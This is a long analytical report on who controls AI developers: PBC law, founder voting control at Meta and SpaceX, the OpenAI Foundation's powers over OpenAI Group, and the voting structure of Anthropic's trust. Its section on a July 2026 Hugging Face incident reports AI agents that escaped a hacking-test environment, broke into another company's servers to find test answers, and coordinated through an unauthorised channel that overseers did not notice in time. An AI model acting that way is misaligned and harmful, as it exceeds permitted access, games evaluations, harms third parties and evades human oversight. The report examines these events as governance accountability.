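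The company, MPower Financing, lends to international students. In early 2025 it was running out of cash, and two of its lenders offered a rescue that would let them convert their loans into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Converting everything would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to 85% and reduce a 10% shareholder's stake to about 2%. Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes how a committee of three independent directors hired advisers, looked for better offers and approved the deal. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not looked hard enough.

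Under the Revlon rule, named after a 1986 case, directors of an ordinary Delaware company who sell control must try to get the best price reasonably available for shareholders. In a case involving MPower, a public benefit corporation (PBC), Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that the rule cannot govern PBC directors, because they have to consider more than price. He left open whether courts should examine such sales more closely than other decisions. The shareholders lost because they challenged only the search for a better price and did not allege that the directors were uninformed about MPower's students or its public benefit.

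The ruling gives a PBC's directors more freedom to accept a lower offer from a careful buyer over a higher one from a reckless buyer. But the directors in this case used their freedom to let two lenders take control cheaply, and the same protection could cover a PBC's board that gave in to its funders. The shareholders complained about money, so the case gives little guidance on what would happen if shareholders accused a board of neglecting its mission. Cooley notes that the court twice mentioned that the shareholders had not asked for the company's records before suing. A shareholder who suspected that Anthropic's board had ignored a safety report would be wise to demand the minutes first.

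### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61% of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal listed by the investor network PRI in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. He owns only about 13% of the stock, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. In the listing, the proposal's supporters say that 84% of outside shareholders voted for equal voting rights in 2024. Even if every outside shareholder had voted, 84% of the remaining 39% would have been only about a third of all votes.

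Outside shareholders tried again in May 2026. Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc* (2026) lists ten shareholder proposals, including ones on equal votes, oversight of AI data, the privacy risks of chatbots and tying executives' pay to child safety. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that they were defeated. Meta itself lists its founder's control of a majority of the votes as a risk for investors, as ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors, pointed out.

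Zuckerberg has most of the votes at Meta and can decide every board election, but shareholders can still sue him and the other directors. Some brought a derivative suit in Delaware over the company's handling of users' privacy, seeking $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former directors and officers. The two sides settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial.

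SpaceX, which owns xAI, has made votes and lawsuits much less useful to its outside shareholders. Elon Musk was to hold about 82% of its votes and roughly half of its shares after its June 2026 listing, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Under a Texas law passed in 2025, the company requires shareholders to own 3% of it before they can bring a derivative suit. To reach 3%, investors who bought in the listing would have to combine more than 60% of the shares on sale. To put most proposals to a vote, shareholders must have held 3% for six months and must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes.

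A federal court in Texas upheld another company's 3% rule in March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Texas court upholds first SB 29 shareholding threshold bylaw* (2026). The rule blocks more claims in Texas than it would in Delaware. According to the National Law Review, Delaware shareholders can bring many claims against directors in their own names, but Texas directors owe their duties only to the company, so shareholders of a listed company there generally have to use a derivative suit. Shareholders who do reach 3% must then prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers, and careless safety testing would probably not qualify.

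SpaceX's bylaws also ban class actions, in which many investors pool small claims. If a false statement cut the value of 100 shares bought at $135 by a fifth, the investor would lose $2,700, far less than a lawyer would charge. Investors who sue alone give up the right to a jury and must start in a Texas business court. Congress gave federal courts sole power to hear the most important kind of securities-fraud claim, so a judge may well rule that the Texas court cannot hear it. The claim then goes to private arbitration.

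SpaceX presents arbitration as a fallback, but Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* argues that the company designed its bylaws to send fraud claims there. SpaceX was the first major company to use a new federal policy that lets companies go public with such clauses, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer to Implement the SEC's New* (2026). The Texas Lawbook reported that New York's state and city comptrollers and California's largest public pension fund objected in a letter that May. Investors still bought the shares. SpaceX admits that courts have not tested several of these provisions, so courts may not enforce some of them.

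### How xAI and DeepMind lost their safeguards

xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, promised in its founding documents to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required it to have its performance assessed every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. Delaware's requirements are less strict in this respect. But in May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, xAI gave up its benefit-corporation status, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*.

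Nobody outside xAI had the power to object. Leaving PBC status has also become easier in Delaware, which since 2020 has required only an ordinary majority of shareholders' votes. A founder or group of investors with most of the votes can therefore end the balancing duty if the board agrees, unless the company's charter requires a larger majority.

DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, and its leaders later spent years negotiating for more independent governance. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to Fudzilla (2021), Demis Hassabis told staff that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's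 work.

Alphabet had little reason to agree, because it owned all of DeepMind and paid its bills. There were no other shareholders to vote or sue, and the founders could only threaten to leave. The commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Google has since broken the terms on which Hassabis sold the company, by letting the US military use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could have demanded votes or a veto in writing.

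### What a stock-market listing adds

A listed company in the US must publish audited accounts every year, unaudited ones every quarter and a list of the main risks to its business. It must announce within four business days that a chief executive or director has left. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, it must also describe the disagreement. At Anthropic, this rule could allow a director chosen by the trust to make a safety dispute public by resigning.

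Investors can sue over false statements. Those who bought shares in the listing only have to prove that the prospectus was wrong or incomplete about something important, not that the company meant to mislead them. For later statements, investors have to show that the company lied or was reckless. A listed developer that boasts about its safety testing therefore takes a legal risk if the testing is poor. An unlisted company with a few well-informed investors hardly faces this risk.

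However, these rules cover what matters to investors, so a test showing that a model could help someone make a weapon may stay secret if it is unlikely to affect the company's finances. Disclosure also does not prevent anything by itself. SpaceX described its limits on lawsuits at length and then listed with them in place. If a rushed model shuts down a town's water supply and the developer's shares fall from $100 to $70, an investor with 1,000 shares may be able to claim $30,000 for misleading safety statements, but the households without water have no claim under securities law.

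### Regulators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without being a shareholder. It has limited power over genuine charities but can act against ordinary companies and PBCs, including those controlled by a charity. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions.

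The FTC has also restricted Mark Zuckerberg, whom other shareholders could not outvote because he held a majority of the votes. In 2019 it fined Facebook (now Meta) $5 billion for breaking an earlier legal order on users' privacy. The settlement required Facebook to create an independent privacy committee on its board and ended Zuckerberg's sole control over privacy decisions. But the FTC could act only because Facebook had broken that specific order, and no comparable order covers the dangers of advanced AI.

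### Shareholders and the public

Shareholders and the public both want to avoid an accident that would ruin the company, but their interests conflict when the company would keep the profits from a risk and strangers would bear most of the harm. A founder with most of the votes might still choose caution out of conscience, and impatient investors could not interfere, but nobody could make a less scrupulous founder do the same.

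Large pension and index funds own a little of almost every listed company, so they share in the losses that one company causes others. Suppose a fund owns 1% of every listed company, and a rushed AI release earns the developer $10 billion but costs other listed companies $30 billion in cyberattacks. The fund gains $100 million and loses $300 million, so its managers should vote for delay even if they care only about returns. At Meta and SpaceX they would be outvoted. Even where their votes count, a vote based on returns ignores any harm to people that doesn't reduce the profits of a company the fund owns.

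## Does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI's business?

The Foundation has the legal power to replace the board of OpenAI's business and to stop it from releasing a model. It is less clear that the Foundation would use these powers against the company's wishes, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

The OpenAI Foundation's powers come mostly from the terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware ended their reviews in October 2025. OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware issued a statement with nearly the same commitments.

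### Appointing and removing directors

The Foundation holds the Class N shares in OpenAI Group. While it keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a large part of the business or, with some exceptions, create other shares that carry votes for directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

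The Foundation has less control over removing directors than over appointing them. The memorandum gives it the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not for Private Gain, which examined the company's certificate of incorporation in November 2025, found that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a director. The other shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any 12 months, currently three of nine directors.

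Such a vote would be hard to win. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so a campaign it opposed would have needed about 90% of the remaining 74%. Microsoft alone could have blocked that campaign, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held only 47%. Shareholders could still pressure a director who put the mission first, but the Foundation would choose any replacement.

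### Safety decisions

OpenAI Group's directors balance profit against other interests on most questions, as directors of any public benefit corporation do, but the memorandum requires them to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security. Most such companies' boards could lawfully decide that lost sales matter more than a danger to outsiders. OpenAI Group's board cannot consider shareholders' losses when it decides these questions.

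The Safety and Security Committee, made up of Foundation directors, oversees how the company develops and releases models. It has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model falls within OpenAI's risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

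The memorandum does not define "safety and security". A Foundation board resolution from September 2024 and a contract between the Foundation and the company set out the committee's powers in more detail, but OpenAI has published neither. A contract to supply AI to the military might count as a safety decision, in which directors may not consider profit, or as an ordinary sale, in which they may. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed its contract with the Pentagon.

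The Foundation also lost the power to decide not to sell AGI at all in the restructuring. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the Foundation to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI. The Foundation now has only its safety powers and its control of board seats.

### Notice to the attorneys general

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a new controlling owner for the company, a change to the company's mission, weaker Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice does not count until it includes all the important facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense. The Foundation must also announce material changes to the safety committee's authority in advance, but the memorandum does not set a number of days.

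Regular meetings are meant to keep the attorney general informed between such changes. Foundation directors must be available to meet twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It had not published one by September 2026, when the first was nearly due.

### What happens on a breach

The memorandum contains no fines or automatic penalties. Disputes go to the state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on OpenAI's information being accurate and complete when he agreed not to object to the restructuring. He reserved all his office's rights, so the office could presumably act if OpenAI had misled it. The office could also sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting the mission,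 as it could the directors of any charity. Members of the public are not parties to the agreement and probably cannot enforce it.

A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had missed a deadline, but not whether directors who approved a risky model had been thinking about the share price. Not for Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require the safety committee to record its reasons whenever it decides on a major release, but the memorandum includes no such requirement.

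### Nine directors on both boards

OpenAI says it put the same people on the boards of the Foundation and the company "to avoid fragmented governance". When the restructuring took effect, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also served on the company's board. Two bank chiefs joined both boards in July 2026.

The memorandum gave the Foundation a year to find a second director who would serve only on its own board. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer without a vote. He advises the US government's centre for testing AI models, but will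 take no part in the centre's model evaluations or its work on OpenAI.

Christiano is not an obvious ally of management. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports his warning that humans could soon irreversibly lose control of AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But if removing a company director takes a majority of the Foundation's board, Christiano and Kolter would need four more votes, all from people who sit on the company's board themselves.

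Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. A coalition of critics lists several in its one-year *OpenAI Report Card* and describes them as part of a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain adds that the two bank chiefs' companies are significant OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

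Because the two boards share directors, the Foundation's board would mostly be judging its own members' work. A director who serves on both boards can still oppose management. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and is still a director.

### Who decides whether to release a model?

OpenAI's executives usually decide whether a model is safe enough. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, describes the procedure in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The Foundation's safety committee can intervene, so it makes the final decision only if it learns of a problem in time and chooses to act.

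Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays, and that its requests for more information had held up other models "many other times". He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives send it. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee used its powers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delays hurt the company.

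Every member of the committee is a part-time director. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The Foundation also had no chief executive. The lack of staff would be easy to fix, because the memorandum requires the company to provide the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much is needed, the Foundation's board decides.

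Taylor may not think overseeing safety is a job for Foundation staff. Asked at the trial whether the Foundation employed AI safety researchers, Taylor called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". A charity can oversee a company without doing its own research, but it needs people who can check the company's claims.

### The Hugging Face incident

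In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. About 1,200 AI agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and around 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

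OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs, according to Not For Private Gain's account, which draws on the company's technical report. A team noticed the agents using an improvised message board as early as May. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later.

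The safety committee's known role began after the attack. OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the investigation, that staff were briefing it regularly on temporary security controls, and that it would review the findings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings, or whether the committee ordered any changes.

In August, OpenAI paused some training and testing and said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By then, a model called Astra appeared to be approaching the framework's "critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, though it had promised to review it at least yearly. That version did not mention the committee's power to halt a release.

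Power over releases would not have prevented this incident, because one of the models was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The committee also oversees development and could have demanded safer testing, but only if it had known about the agents' message board or the June warning. The California attorney general's ongoing investigation of the incident may reveal what the committee knew.

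### The Foundation's wealth

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with about $167 billion, more than any other US charity. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this wealth depends on one company's share price:

| Holding at the end of 2025 | Value | Loss if it falls by 10% |
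|---|---|---|
| Shares in OpenAI Group | $140.2 billion | $14.0 billion |
| Rights to more shares | $26.8 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Total | $167.0 billion | $16.7 billion |

The loss of $16.7 billion would be about 400 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. The true loss could be higher, because the rights pay out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, and the value of such rights usually falls faster than the share price.

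A fall is plausible. OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November 2026, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes, which also published *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The Foundation granted about $41 million in 2025, or $1 for every $4,000 it owned at the end of the year. The money went to more than 200 organisations for purposes such as AI literacy and veterans' mental health. In March 2026 the Foundation pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, Fortune (2026) reported. By December it had approved that amount and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. It has also promised $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to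 AI, but has not said when it will spend the money.

A private foundation of the same size would have to spend about 5% of its assets a year, or roughly $8 billion. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that this rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still counts as a public charity. Selling billions of dollars of unlisted shares every year would be difficult, but Not For Private Gain calls the slow pace of spending surprising for an organisation whose leaders expect AGI soon.

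### How the money could affect safety decisions

Suppose the safety committee is considering a delay that would cut OpenAI's share price by 10%. The mission-only rule forbids its members from weighing the loss to shareholders, and the Foundation is a shareholder. But a director who wanted to protect the share price could argue that the Foundation would lose $16.7 billion that could fund a great deal of medical research, which also benefits humanity. The memorandum does not settle whether the rule allows this argument.

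Ofer Eldar, a law professor at Berkeley, and Mark Ørberg of Copenhagen Business School discuss this change more broadly in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They argue that the charity used to exist mainly to make sure the business developed AI safely, but the business now also exists to earn money for the charity. They compare this arrangement with the foundations that control Novo Nordisk, IKEA and Carlsberg. OpenAI can now defend a controversial contract as income for good causes. This could make the Foundation a weaker check on the business, since both it and the investors now gain when profits rise.

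Not for Private Gain raises particular concern about the Foundation's rights to extra shares, arguing that the tenfold share-price target attached to them could bias the safety committee towards speed. The target requires average growth of about 17% a year, but only the share price at the end of the 15 years counts. A six-month delay in 2026 would therefore matter little unless OpenAI permanently lost ground to its rivals. The Foundation's ordinary shares are probably a bigger temptation, because a delay would lower their value immediately.

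The Foundation's and the company's financial interests can also conflict. OpenAI has proposed that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake, but has not said whether it would issue new shares or use existing ones for its own contribution. At the end of 2025, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $27 billion. If the company issued new shares, all owners would share the cost, and the Foundation would lose about $7 billion. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would bear the full $27 billion cost and the other investors would lose nothing. Nine of the people responsible for defending the Foundation's interests also sit on the company's board.

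### The case that the control is strong

Taylor calls OpenAI's structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said it "requires primacy for safety and security", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Bonta predicted that "safety will be prioritized", according to The Fletcher School.

On paper, the case that the Foundation controls OpenAI's business is good. Under OpenAI's original plan, the charity would have been a minority shareholder with no special authority over safety, and the attorneys general would have lost most of their authority over the business. Now the attorneys general can ask why the Foundation did not remove a reckless director or halt a dangerous model. OpenAI's directors may not consider profit on safety questions, and a Foundation committee can stop a release. Ordinary public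 benefit corporations have neither rule. The attorneys general also meet regularly with OpenAI, whereas before 2025 they would have had to open an inquiry to learn much.

The foundation's control is still weaker than before 2025, when the charity managed the whole business and its mission came before profit in every decision. The arrangement is also less new than the announcements suggested. The safety committee already existed, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* argued that the terms largely preserved the status quo and that the boards were almost identical, with members who mostly deferred to Altman.

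### The critics' case

The coalition's report card concludes that OpenAI "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". The coalition considers Christiano's appointment the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety. It also notes that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The coalition thinks it was never realistic to expect the same directors to put the mission first while seeking higher valuations.

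The report card also says that OpenAI dropped references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. This is less serious than it sounds, because the memorandum leaves the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation unchanged, and Delaware's summary of that mission still includes the "safe development" of AGI.

Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, makes a legal argument that does not depend on directors' motives. Lawmakers designed the PBC for businesses that start out seeking profit and add a public purpose, whereas OpenAI started with a public purpose and added profit. Goldblatt argues that this reversal causes three parts of the law to work badly:

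- The law protects directors who give up some profit for the public good. At OpenAI, it also protects directors who give up some of the mission for profit.
- Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions. In a company with a mission to protect, those may be the decisions that most need policing.
- A court has no standard for judging whether directors balanced profit fairly against a goal as vague as benefiting humanity.

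The mission-only rule answers part of this argument, because directors deciding on safety consider only the mission and have no competing interests to balance. Directors who are excused from damages can also still be subject to a court order. But Goldblatt's argument applies in full to decisions that OpenAI classifies as commercial, and nobody outside the company knows how it separates those from safety decisions.

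Goldblatt also argues that no version of PBC law would address the biggest risks, such as constant commercial pressure that never requires a formal decision, an executive who bypasses the board, or demands from a government. Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demands in February 2026 despite having fewer formal safeguards than OpenAI, which did not visibly resist. Goldblatt attributes the difference to the conviction of Anthropic's leadership. One dispute is weak evidence for this, but the Hugging Face incident supports the point about formal decisions, because continuing a test after a warning did not require 21 days' notice or a vote on a release.

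### Aprill's middle view

Aprill told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the charity mostly making grants. But Aprill added that because so many directors serve on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

The public record fits this view best. The safety committee has delayed models, so it has some real power. But there is no public example of the Foundation removing a company director or forcing the company into a costly decision that its executives opposed. Such a conflict might never become public, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that the Foundation would give in.

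### Plans for a stock-market listing

OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 for a stock market listing and says it has not decided on the timing, according to Inside Philanthropy. Eldar and Ørberg mention a possible valuation of $1 trillion. At that valuation, the Foundation's 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would reduce its value by $26 billion. Once OpenAI was listed, executives and directors would also see within minutes how the market reacted to a delayed model.

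OpenAI would have to give California 21 days' notice of a listing only if it also involved one of the four changes that require notice, such as weaker Class N rights. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights and the safety committee's contract would survive a listing. New shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake, but this would barely weaken its ability to block shareholder votes to remove directors. If new investors received 10% of the company, the Foundation's 26% would become 23.4%, and removing a director against its wishes would take 87% of the other shares instead of 90%.

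A listing could also reduce the Foundation's conflict of interest by making its shares easier to sell. Its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N stock, so it could apparently sell ordinary shares and keep control. If it had moved half of its $140.2 billion stake into other investments, a 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost it about $7 billion instead of $14 billion. It would have to sell slowly, because investors might take a large sale by the controlling owner as a bad sign.

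## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can overrule outside investors on who sits on the board. It elects four of the seven directors, and investors can decide the other three seats only if the founders disagree among themselves. Overruling the founders is harder, because the trust needs all four of its directors in place and voting together, and Anthropic's employees can have the final say over one of those four seats.

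### From a committee to a board majority

The founders wrote an early version of the trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for a 2021 funding round. In 2023 they turned it into a trust and created a special class of shares for it. Anthropic explained that AI could do great harm to people who never deal with the company, while corporate law pushes directors to put shareholders' finances first. It wanted the trustees to focus on extreme risks and did not expect them to interfere in everyday business. For example, the trustees could give executives a reason to test future models for catastrophic dangers instead of caring only about reaching the market first.

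The trust gained its power in steps. Anthropic's board then had five seats, and the trust would elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Investors got their own seat at the same time. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said the slow start would let it correct mistakes.

The trust was slow to use its power. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter, dates the last step to November 2024. But directors chosen by the trust apparently did not outnumber the others until April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drugmaker Novartis, joined the board, which by then had seven seats. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned the next month, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. His seat was still empty in late October, so the trust had held a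 majority for only a few weeks by then.

### The trustees

The trust has five seats for trustees, and four were filled at the time of the listing. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

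Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only Shah is still a trustee. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, so the trust works like a charity's self-perpetuating board. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. According to Zinner, they must give the nominating committee of Anthropic's board advance notice of an appointment. The 2023 rules also required them to consult the company's directors and chief executive, but shareholders get no vote.

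Trustees cannot hold a financial stake in Anthropic, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company still has a financial reason not to upset its executives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. A waiting period between leaving the trust and joining the company would reduce this conflict of interest.

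The directors the trustees elect may also have interests that the trustees lack. US companies often pay directors partly in shares, which Anthropic has given as a reason boards tend to favour shareholders.

The trustees need information to judge management. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes an agreement that lets the trustees request any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential data or avoiding a cost that clearly exceeds the benefit.

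### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's shares separate votes from profits to an unusual degree. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Full |
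| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Full |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | None |

The founders needed a special share because they own so little of the company. Dario Amodei held about 2% before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the listing price, and has promised to give away 80% of their stake. Giving those shares away would not weaken the founders' control, because their 50.1% comes from the Class F share.

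Selling more stock does not weaken the trust's power either. If Amazon sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally turn into Class A shares and gain votes. The buyer then shares the same 49.9% of the vote with every other Class A holder.

### Who decides what

The trust's share ("four of seven") and the founders' share ("50.1%") give power over different decisions, so comparing the two figures is misleading. Together, the trust and the founders can elect the whole board.

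| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Four board seats | The trust, though employees may decide one of them |
| Three board seats | The founders, if most of them agree |
| The chief executive's job | A majority of the board |
| A merger or a change to the charter | The board first, then shareholders |
| New trustees | A majority of the trustees |
| Everyday strategy and products | Management, under the board's supervision |

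Delaware law generally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger. The trust's directors and the founders can therefore each block a sale that the other group wants, and neither needs the outside investors' support to do so.

The trust also receives advance notice of some major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gives its directors time to object. But the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Anthropic's filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

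The trust may need further approval for one of its four directors, the "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and let employees vote on the choice. It can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes this power as the board's check on the trust. Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee.

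### If the trust wants a new chief executive

Suppose the trustees decide that Dario Amodei has misled them about a dangerous model and should go. They have to act through the board. Assume the three directors outside the trust's control, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, all vote to keep him.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four trust directors agree | 4 | 3 | Amodei goes |
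| One trust director sides with Amodei | 3 | 4 | Amodei stays |
| One trust seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Amodei probably stays |
| One trust seat is empty and Amodei may not vote | 3 | 2 | Amodei goes |

A tied vote normally fails. Before the listing, the charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he almost certainly would in a vote on his own job.

In the second situation, the trust could replace the director who sided with Amodei. It can do this freely for three of its four seats. But if that director holds the designated seat, the nominating committee could send the removal to an employee vote, and employees would effectively be voting on whether Amodei should stay.

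OpenAI's experience suggests that the trust could easily lose such a vote. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Sam Altman's return in 2023, and Anthropic's employees also own shares whose price might fall if the company lost a founder. The trustees can protect themselves by appointing someone they trust to the designated seat long before a dispute starts.

Even a successful dismissal would leave the founders with a lot of power. They could keep Amodei on the board, and they would still hold a majority of general shareholder votes. They could also resign as employees and encourage colleagues to follow. The trust has a stronger legal position than OpenAI's old board had, but no better way to keep researchers from leaving.

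### If the founders disagree

The founders' company votes the Class F share as a block, so any four of its seven members can direct all of the share's votes. Four founders together own a little over 5% of Anthropic, but they can choose three directors and decide most shareholder resolutions. Dario and Daniela Amodei need two more founders to agree with them to control the block.

If the founders cannot form a majority, their share of the vote splits in the same proportion as the Class A vote. Suppose three founders support a board candidate, three oppose and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60 to 40 in favour. The founders' share also splits 60 to 40, and the candidate wins with 60% of the total.

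A deadlock therefore lets ordinary shareholders decide, although the founders can still vote their own Class A shares. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, which could help in a close contest. Even if outside investors won all three seats, the trust would choose the other four.

The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic. Class A holders would then elect three directors by ordinary vote. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. Investors would then have many more votes but still no majority on the board.

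### If a seat is empty

With one of its seats empty, the trust loses its majority on other decisions too. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a new model, and the trust's three sitting directors want to delay its release while the other three do not. The vote is tied, so the motion to delay fails. Under the charter before the listing, Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken the tie, because the decision would not have concerned his own job.

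The trust can usually solve this problem by appointing someone. If the empty seat is the designated one, the nominating committee could delay the appointment by refusing the candidate and calling an employee vote.

Vacancies among the trustees can also cause deadlock. Four trustees can split evenly over whom to put on Anthropic's board, and the same split could stop them from choosing a fifth trustee. Existing directors would presumably stay in place meanwhile, which would suit management if it was happy with them.

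### Can shareholders still remove the trust's powers?

The 2023 design included an investor removal clause, which let shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make such changes:

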